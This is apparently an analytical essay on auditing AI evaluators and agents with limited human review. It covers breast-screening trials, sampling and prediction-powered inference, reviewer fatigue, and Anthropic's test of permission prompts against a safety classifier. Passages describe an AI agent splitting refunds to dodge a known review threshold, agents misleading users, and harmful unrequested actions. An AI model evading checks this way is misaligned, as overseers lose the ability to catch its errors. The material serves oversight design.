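The best evidence on letting AI decide how much human attention each case gets comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a system in which software scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. The trial randomly assigned women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

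*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. The AI-supported system found more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, which implies that roughly 12 per cent of examinations went to two readers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
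| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. Their rate was the main question in the latest analysis, published in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a large increase but does not show a decrease. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48).

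The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, so the value of the extra detections is unclear. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software assigned two readers to the riskiest examinations or because it gave radiologists decision support, and the trial cannot separate these effects. A larger English trial should add evidence on AI-aided screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

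The MASAI results are encouraging for moving attention towards risky cases, but they provide little evidence about removing it altogether, because at least one person still read every mammogram. A radiologist could still find a cancer that the software had scored 2. In the running example, a person will almost never see a wrong judgment with a low score.

Such scores can miss many of the cases that people also miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian screening data to compare the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers the figures were 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening, so no software could have caught them all. But the upgrade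 improved the software on cancers that radiologists already find and not on the ones they miss. A company that tests its ranking on errors its reviewers have confirmed could likewise measure an improvement that does not extend to the errors they miss. If the "90 out of 100" in the example came from such a test, it would be too high.

### Finding errors the ranking misses

Screening programmes learn about their misses because a woman with an interval cancer usually sees a doctor. A company has to set up its own ways of finding missed errors. The table gives four ways to use the 50 reviews outside the top 250 to look for the ten missed errors. It assumes that eight of the ten are among the next 10,000 cases in the ranking. It also assumes that a different evaluator recognises five of the ten and wrongly objects to one sound judgment in 10,000, and that customers complain about three of the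 ten and about 150 sound judgments.

| Where the 50 reviews go | Cases to choose from | Missed errors among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything outside the top 250 | 999,750 | 10 | One in five and a half years |
| The next 10,000 in the ranking | 10,000 | 8 | One in 25 days |
| Complaints | 153 | 3 | One a day |
| A different evaluator's objections | 105 | 5 | 2.4 a day |

Sampling more heavily from the middle of the risk range takes no more reviews than a plain random draw and finds errors 80 times as often. That gain depends on the errors being near misses, and errors the evaluators feel sure about will rank near the bottom. Some reviews should therefore still go to the lowest-ranked cases. Ten a day will almost never catch a rare error there, but they would take only about ten days to reveal a fault affecting 1 per cent of low-risk cases. The company should record each case's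 chance of selection, because any later estimate of the overall error rate depends on it.

Running a different evaluator over the unflagged cases finds the most missed cases, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used this approach. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result, and if the software's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it. This worked better than conventional reading.

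A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a different kind of evidence as well as a different reader. Its software picked out women at high risk from among those whose mammograms had looked normal. Those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). MRI finds more tumours than mammography but costs too much to offer everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*), so the software selected a small group. A company could copy this by giving the second evaluator evidence the first one never saw, such as payment records instead of the customer conversation. OpenAI's practice of passing a random 5 per cent of unflagged runs to a stronger model has a similar purpose.

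Complaints are valuable because they do not depend on any evaluator's opinion, but they are one-sided. A customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to report it, so a company that learned only from complaints would keep making its evaluators more lenient. People, or at least a different model, should sort the complaints, because the evaluator that made a mistake will tend to dismiss complaints about it.

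Dividing the 50 reviews among several rows of the table is safer than putting them all into the best one, because the table's figures rest on guesses that may be wrong. If reviewers took 20 of the different evaluator's objections and ten cases each from complaints, the middle of the range and everything else, they would find about eight missed errors a week.

### Announcing which cases people will check

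If the company announces that a person reviews every refund over $500, an AI agent trained to close cases quickly, or a dishonest customer, can split a $900 refund into two of $450 to avoid review. Economists encountered a different form of this problem when they asked whether supervision limits the size of firms.

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) models employees who would rather not work and supervisors who divide their time equally among their subordinates. Employees caught idling lose pay for the idle time, while unchecked employees receive full pay, so people work more when a check is more likely. The same is true of supervisors, so someone has to supervise them too.

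If employees know exactly when someone is watching, they work only then. Getting ten people to work half of each week therefore takes five person-weeks of supervision. The supervisors also work only while watched, so supervising them takes another five person-weeks, and so on up to the owner, who has only one. Adding layers of supervisors doesn't help, and the firm stays tiny.

If employees cannot tell when a check is coming, one supervisor can keep several people working in a given week. The owner can then use the same number of subordinates per supervisor, pay and chance of a check at every level. If the firm is profitable with one layer of supervision, each added layer makes it more profitable, so the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size.

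Camacho and White replied in the same journal three years later, in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1981). Economists still disagree about how much of the result holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who believe that every hierarchy eventually loses control, say that Camacho and White refuted the theory mathematically, but do not set out the refutation. Mookherjee presents the original proof as sound and describes later models in which the result holds under different assumptions, such as judging supervisors by their workers' output or having supervisors with overlapping teams check one another. He is more worried by collusion, because the original model assumes that supervisors report honestly. In one example by Datta, supervisors and workers who cover for each other do limit the firm's size.

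The distinction between predictable and unpredictable checks is the part that matters for evaluators, and it does not depend on whether firms can grow without limit. But unpredictable checks work only if they are reasonably likely. In the same model, people do less and less work as the chance of a check falls towards zero. The 50 random reviews give each ordinary judgment about a one in 20,000 chance of being checked, so a penalty would have to be about 20,000 times the gain from cheating to deter anyone. Deterrence therefore has to come from AI layers that read every case, and people have to check those layers. This is more feasible than checking human supervisors because all copies of an evaluator behave alike, so 300 reviews of one model's verdicts are evidence about every copy. The reviews are good evidence only if the evaluator cannot tell which verdicts a person will read.

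The company can therefore publish how many cases people review, and that any case might be one of them, but should keep the cutoff score and the random draw secret. It should make the draw after the evaluator has returned its verdict, so that the evaluator can't tell from the instructions, format or timing which cases will be reviewed. If the company has to announce a fixed rule, it can also review a substantial share of the cases just below the line, chosen at random. For example, if people also review one in five refunds between $300 and $500, and someone splits a $900 refund into two of $450, there is a 36 per cent chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them.

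## Estimating the errors nobody saw

On a day when ten reviewers read 300 of the evaluators' judgments, nobody reads the other 999,700. If the 300 were chosen at random, they still provide evidence about the rest, just as a poll of a thousand people does about a country.

Even if the reviewers find no errors in the 300 sampled judgments, the evaluators may still be making some. If the evaluators get a share p of all judgments wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. At a million judgments a day, that still allows about 10,000 errors.

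The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If n random checks find no errors, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/n. The table applies the rule to the 50 random reviews a day that the company set aside earlier.

| Random reviews with no errors | Days at 50 a day | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors a day this allows |
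|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 6 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 0.01% | 100 |

A company whose evaluators make 100 serious errors a day would rarely reach the last row, because 30,000 random reviews would turn up three of those errors on average. One error in 300 reviews raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to drug trials that recorded no harm, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers notice only half the errors in front of them, 300 clean reviews support an upper limit of 2 per cent on the error rate, not 1.

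### Why coverage hardly matters for an average

The rule of three depends on the number of reviews, not on the million outputs. The margin of error for an average is also almost unaffected by the total. Suppose reviewers pass 89 per cent of a random 300 outputs. The 95 per cent margin of error for the share of all outputs that meet the criteria is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/300), or 3.5 percentage points. To adjust for the total number of outputs, a statistician multiplies this margin by roughly the square root of the share that nobody reviewed.

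| Outputs a day | Coverage with 300 reviews | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 3% | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | ±3.5 points |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003% | ±3.5 points |

Coverage of 0.03 per cent is therefore enough for a usable average, and the same 300 reviews would give an equally precise one if volume rose tenfold. But they can't measure how often a disaster happens if it happens ten times a day. They would almost always find none, which is also consistent with as many as 10,000 a day. The precision of the average depends on the number of reviews, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

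### Prediction-powered inference

So far the estimate has not used the AI evaluators' verdicts, which are plentiful but may be biased. The human verdicts are scarce but, for now, assumed correct. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two without assuming anything about how good the model is. The method averages the AI verdicts over all cases, then subtracts a correction called the rectifier, which is the average difference (AI minus human) on the cases that people labelled. For a simple average, the method is a version of the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

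In the running example, the evaluators pass 92 per cent of the million outputs. The company has people label a random sample of 300, with these results.

| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators passed it | 264 | 12 | 276 |
| Evaluators failed it | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 267 | 33 | 300 |

The evaluators were too generous 12 times and too harsh three times, so on balance they passed nine too many in 300, or 3 per cent. The corrected pass rate is 92 − 3 = 89 per cent. About 110,000 outputs a day fail the criteria, against the 80,000 that the evaluators report. (These are failures of every kind, most of them minor, so the figure is far higher than the 100 serious errors.)

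The corrected estimate has a margin of 2.5 points, against 3.5 from the human labels alone, because the gap between the human and evaluator verdicts varies less than the human verdicts do. The human verdicts have a variance of 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.098. The gap is zero in 285 of the 300 cases, and its variance is only 0.049. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.049/300), plus a negligible amount for the evaluators' average, which is based on a million verdicts. Halving the variance reduces the margin as much as doubling the sample, so the 300 reviews give about the same precision as 600 would without the correction.

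The gain depends on close agreement between the evaluators and the reviewers. With a pass rate of 89 per cent, the gain disappears once they disagree on about one case in ten. An evaluator that passed everything without reading it would disagree with the reviewers on only 11 per cent of cases.

Beyond that point the original method is worse than ignoring the evaluators. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the AI verdicts an adjustable weight, which shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative. In the worked example the best weight is about 0.83, and the margin barely changes. The company has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds a little error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between AI and human labels must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid a result worse than human labels alone. That is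 0.06 for 300 labels and 0.14 for 50. Pass/fail verdicts do not follow a bell curve, so these are rough guides, but the worked example's correlation of about 0.72 is far above them.

To plan an audit, a company can choose the margin of error it wants and calculate how many reviews it needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) supplies formulas and software for this. With the figures above, a margin of one point requires about 1,900 random reviews, compared with 3,800 without the evaluators' judgments. At 50 reviews a day, the 1,900 would take about 38 days.

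### Correcting a score from the evaluator's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, here 264 of 267, or 98.9 per cent. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 21 of 33, or 63.6 per cent. The corrected pass rate is (raw pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which again comes to 89 per cent.

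Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI evaluators and show that an uncorrected score can be wrong in either direction. An evaluator with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity overstates a service's pass rate when the true rate is below 75 per cent and understates it when the true rate is higher.

The older method, Rogan–Gladen, is less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance in large samples. In the worked example, the Rogan–Gladen margin is 3.4 points, barely better than the 3.5 without any AI verdicts. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None gave a more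 precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a small model was good enough to improve on the human labels.

The Rogan–Gladen formula works better when the human labels are out of date. Suppose the company labelled its 300 cases last month and the service has since deteriorated, so that only 70 per cent of outputs are now good. The evaluators treat good and bad work as they did before, and they pass 80 per cent. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's gap of 3 points between AI and human verdicts and reports 77 per cent, while the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 70. The gap widens when there is more bad work to misjudge, but the error rates for good and bad work can stay the same. With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

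A judge's error rates may not carry over from one model's work to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same set of human labels, the result could confidently favour the wrong model. A company comparing two versions of its service should label a sample from each.

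The formula divides by this quality measure, so a low score magnifies every mistake in the correction. The evaluators in the worked example score 0.63. If a company's evaluators score 0.1, improving the criteria will probably help more than any choice of formula.

### Spending labels across several layers

When a hierarchy has a cheap evaluator below a careful one, each layer can correct the one beneath it. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade. The cheap evaluator judges every item, the careful one judges a random subset, and people label a small sample of that subset. The estimate is the cheap evaluator's average score, plus the average of the careful score minus the cheap score, plus the average of the human score minus the careful score.

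Suppose the careful evaluator, at 10 cents a verdict, judges a random 50,000 of the million, and people disagree with it on nine of their 300 cases, six where it was too generous and three where it was too harsh. The margin falls to about 2.0 points. Having it judge all million would raise its daily bill from $5,000 to $100,000 and leave the margin at 2.0, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels. The 50,000 have to be chosen at random, as in OpenAI's 5 per cent sample, rather than for being the most suspicious.

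Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method decides how many cases to send to each combination of models based on the cost of each and how closely its scores follow human scores. In three tests with 250 trusted labels each, it beat the simpler methods at every budget. It relied on cheap models at small budgets and added expensive ones as the budget grew. On Chatbot Arena, the more expensive of two Gemini models was never the best single choice, because its verdicts matched human preferences no more closely than the cheaper model's did. In another test, longer reasoning brought a model's scores more in line with the right answers but did not remove its bias, so human labels were still necessary.

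The best number of human labels per AI verdict depends on their prices. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives this ratio as √((c/C) × E/(V − E)), where c and C are the prices of an AI and a human verdict, E is the average squared gap between them, and V is the variance of the human verdicts. If an AI verdict costs 10 cents and a human one $10, the other figures from the worked example imply that people should label about one in ten of the cases that the AI judges. At that rate, 300 human labels need only about 3,000 AI verdicts. The company needs the rest of its million verdicts to decide individual cases, but they add little to its estimate of the average.

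*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) identifies only two ways to recover the truth from AI readers that disagree. One uses a set of trusted labels, and the other uses at least three readers whose errors are independent of one another once the true answer and the features of the case are known. Copies of one model do not meet this independence condition, and different model families may not either, so adding a third and fourth AI evaluator may not be enough to replace the human labels.

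### When the sample is not random

All these methods need every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The company's usual 300 reviews break the simplest version of this rule, because 250 of them come from the top of a ranking. In the earlier example, those 250 contain 90 serious errors and the 50 random ones usually contain none. Anyone who treated the 300 as a random sample would conclude that 30 per cent of all judgments are seriously wrong.

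Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and their co-authors divide each correction by the case's chance of selection to account for unequal chances. An error in the top 250, where selection was certain, counts once. An error among the 50 random cases counts about 20,000 times, because each stands for that many unopened ones. On a typical day the estimate is 90 errors, close to the true 100, but by the rule of three, 50 clean reviews still allow for up to 60,000 more. If one of the 50 contained an error, the day's estimate would rise to about 20,000.

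Within these rules, the company can still review some types of case more often than others. The best chance of selection for a case is proportional to the square root of its expected squared gap, so if the evaluators are wrong nine times as often on one type of case as on another, cases of that type should be three times as likely to be reviewed.

The company can often detect a biased sample by comparing the evaluators' pass rate in the sample with their overall pass rate. If they pass 92 per cent of all cases, they should pass between about 89 and 95 per cent of a random 300. A rate of 80 per cent would suggest that someone mixed in flagged cases, and 98 per cent that reviewers were skipping awkward ones. The company can also compare the sample with all cases by length, language and type of customer. Swapping a long case for a short one does the most damage when nobody records the swap.

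### When the evaluator or the service changes

A sample describes only the period in which the company drew it. If the pass rate falls from 92 to 88 per cent a month later, the service may be worse, or an update may have made the evaluator stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled cases that the current evaluator keeps rescoring. Changes in the service cannot affect those cases, so if the gap between the evaluator's scores and the human labels changes, the evaluator has changed. Rescoring 300 anchors at 10 cents each would cost $30 a day and take no reviewer time.

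In Li's tests, this method detected a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified the evaluator as the cause in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter scoring prompt had made the service appear to decline. The evaluator has to rescore anchors often enough for a change in its scoring to show in the anchor scores before it shows in the service's scores, or the company will start repairing a healthy service.

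Many teams instead repeat an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives. Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so a team that tests thousands of times will eventually get one. Li's method uses tests whose overall false-alarm rate stays within a set limit no matter how often a team checks.

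Averages also hide local faults. When Li's monitor pooled all topics, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered it, even when the stronger evaluator scored 30 per cent of cases, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately could find the decline. In the running example, a fault that ruins 30 per cent of the cases in a topic making up 1 per cent of the traffic lowers the overall pass rate by 0.3 points, well within the 2.5-point margin. Estimating ten topics separately would leave 30 reviews for each and widen the margin to about 8 points.

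Even when quality declines across the whole service, an alarm can come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulated a model whose error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. Monitoring with human labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530, and adding AI verdicts moved it up only to about step 500.

### When the human labels are wrong

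Errors in the human labels are harder to notice, because the calculation treats those labels as correct. Suppose the reviewers miss a fifth of bad outputs and wrongly fail 1 per cent of good ones. If they pass 89 per cent of outputs, the true pass rate is about 87.3 per cent. With 300 reviews, the interval runs from 86.5 to 91.5 per cent and includes the true rate. With 1,900 reviews, it narrows to between 88 and 90 per cent and excludes the true rate, so the extra reviews make the company more confident in a wrong figure.

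*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tested this in simulations with 50,000 items, a random tenth of which were labelled by two fallible human coders. The labels were used to correct the AI scores and build intervals that should contain the true average 95 per cent of the time. With one coder's labels, the intervals contained it 90 per cent of the time in the easiest of three scenarios and 54 per cent in the hardest. With the two coders' combined label, the figures fell to 82 and 43 per cent. Both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so combining their labels narrowed the intervals without removing the shared errors.

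Their remedy is to have an expert recheck some of the labelled cases. The expert should see a larger share of the cases on which the coders disagreed, but also a random share of those on which they agreed, since otherwise nobody would discover the errors that both made. With these rechecks, the intervals contained the true value 94 to 95 per cent of the time. They suggest rechecking 10 to 25 per cent of the audited cases, or 30 to 75 of the company's 300. The method still relies on correct labels, which now have to come from the expert.

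Some cases have no correct label. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that even an expert cannot label a text that lacks the information the definition requires. Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "can't tell". If they do so for 15 of the 300, the pass rate has a further 5 points of uncertainty that no formula can reduce.

### When reviewers disagree

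Reviewers who have all the information may still reach different verdicts, as the three urologists did with the same transcripts and guidelines. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of 45 expert scientists, pairs judged whether 908 criticisms of research papers were correct. They agreed 85.8 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.28, because most of the criticisms were correct and two people who nearly always answer "correct" will often agree even without much thought. In the company's case, the evaluators and reviewers agree on 95 per cent of outputs and would agree on 83 per cent by chance, so kappa is about 0.71.

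The less people agree on a label, the less an AI evaluator's agreement with them can prove. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items with a kappa of 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. The instructions had left a key phrase, "substantially resolved", open to interpretation, so this consistency did not show that the models were accurate. A company could mistake similar consistency among its own evaluators for accuracy. The study recommends using fewer labels, setting conditions that a reader can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any model against the labels.

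Disagreement among reviewers also widens the margin of error, which the standard formula doesn't account for. Suppose the ten reviewers differ in strictness, so that their pass rates on identical cases would vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each reviewer's strictness then affects all 30 cases they read. If the aim is to estimate what a typical qualified reviewer would decide, the margin rises from 2.5 points to about 3.5, which cancels the entire gain from using the AI verdicts. Having each reviewer read more cases cannot bring the margin below about 2.5 points, because the sample would still reflect only ten people's standards.

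To measure how far its reviewers differ, the company has to give some cases to more than one reviewer and record who judged what. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for variation between raters makes apparent differences between systems less certain and raises the budget needed to establish them. It also found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to spend that budget. This favors having several reviewers judge each of a smaller number of cases, at least until the company knows how much they disagree.

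What the company should do next depends on why its reviewers disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to test whether a task behaves as if it had one right answer or several defensible ones. If reviewers differ on whether a refund matched the policy, someone has made a mistake, and a recheck can settle it. If they differ on whether a reply was considerate, averaging their verdicts gives a pass rate that may match nobody's standard. The company would learn more from the shares of replies that all reviewers passed, that all failed, and that divided them.

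## Keeping human review from becoming automatic approval

Every estimate of unseen errors depends on human verdicts, so it is only as good as the attention reviewers give each case. A reviewer who has passed forty sound cases in a row may pass the forty-first without reading it properly, and the company will record the same approval either way. Researchers studied this problem among baggage screeners, pilots and radiologists long before people began approving the actions of AI agents.

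### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 50 per cent of searches, and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent among radiologists and 95 per cent among baggage screeners, though rarity is probably not the only cause.

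The change seems to be in what people are willing to report, not in what they can see. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each case looks and objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion averages 0 for sound cases and 2.5 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The table shows the results of applying two thresholds to 1,000 cases, ten of them bad.

| Threshold | Bad cases missed | Sound cases stopped | Total mistakes |
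|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.1 of 10 | 105 of 990 | 106 |
| 2 | 3.1 of 10 | 23 of 990 | 26 |

The higher threshold removes three-quarters of the reviewer's mistakes, but nearly three times as many bad cases get through. A reviewer who sees mostly sound cases therefore has a good reason to raise the threshold, and a company that scores reviewers on overall accuracy encourages this.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift of this kind when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else. Professional experience made no reliable difference. Telling people after every search whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies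 reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than one in 100, whereas serious errors in the running example are one in 10,000.

In the running example, ranking removes much of the difficulty, because 90 of the 250 highest-ranked cases are errors. But if reviewers handled the 50 random cases as a separate batch, they would soon expect to find nothing. The company should mix the random cases, unmarked, with the other 250, so that errors make up about 30 per cent of each reviewer's queue.

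### Trusting a system that is usually right

Engineers call a related problem complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should, which hurts performance. Complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

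*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that connected complacency with automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's answer because that takes less effort than checking it. In their account, both come from lapses of attention. Both also tend to increase with workload. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is ending.

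People also struggle to keep watch for hours at a time, whatever they think of the system. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention for that long. Having the evidence available does not solve this either. In flight-simulator studies described in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time in scenarios where they could have checked information that would have exposed the fault. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, participants widely failed to notice that an AI agent was misleading them.

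A better evaluator may therefore help the company less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose an upgrade halves the errors among the cases people review, from 90 to 45 a day, but the reviewers relax and their miss rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. They would still let through 18 errors a day.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest direct test of this with AI agents is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It compares manual mode, in which the agent asks the user before running most commands, with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides instead.

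A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while a classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

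The published totals also show how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people too, so people would have added little as a backstop. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

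Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. If those who reached the fiftieth prompt already tended to click faster, fatigue explains only part of the drop.

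People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This alone is weak evidence of automatic approval, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval. But about a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point turned on that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

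The study has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if people let the agent run longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone protecting their own production database would probably read more carefully, though someone with a deadline might not. The dangerous commands were obvious, so the results show little about how the testers or the classifier would handle doubtful cases. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

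Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

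These results may not hold for the ten reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each case and have no other work in progress. But the estimate of unseen errors depends heavily on attention. If the reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, 300 clean reviews would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer rests on a short formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

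r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of cases they can judge without mistakes. Each case beyond C lowers their chance of catching an error by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. If C is 50, the reviewer catches every error up to the fiftieth case, 80 per cent at the sixtieth and 20 per cent from the ninetieth onwards.

Turan ran the same 125 agent actions through the model at every escalation rate. The best rate was neither very low nor very high. Unsafe actions get through at low rates because the automatic guard wrongly scores some of them as safe, and at high rates because they reach an exhausted reviewer.

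| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this curve instead of measuring it, and its starting point is certainly generous. Even testers who saw Anthropic's dangerous command early in a session caught it only 17 per cent of the time, which is below the rate Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. The proportional declines are closer, at about 70 per cent in Anthropic's test and 80 per cent in the formula.

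Under the formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 10 who judges 30 cases a day does the equivalent of 25.8 perfect reviews. Doubling the caseload to 60 raises that to only 35.6, an increase of 38 per cent. The formula does not account for breaks or recovery.

The harm from escalating too much also depends on the order in which cases reach the reviewer. If the reviewer takes the riskiest cases first, any extra ones come last and can't use up attention that a riskier case needed. Under Turan's assumptions, escalating more could then never make things worse. A company can sort much of a day's queue this way, but not requests from agents waiting for permission, which need an answer at once. It should still scatter the random audit cases through the day, since otherwise the reviewer would always read them when most tired.

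### Two answers to the problem

Anthropic's answer is to take people out of routine approvals in Claude Code. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. When auto mode's classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

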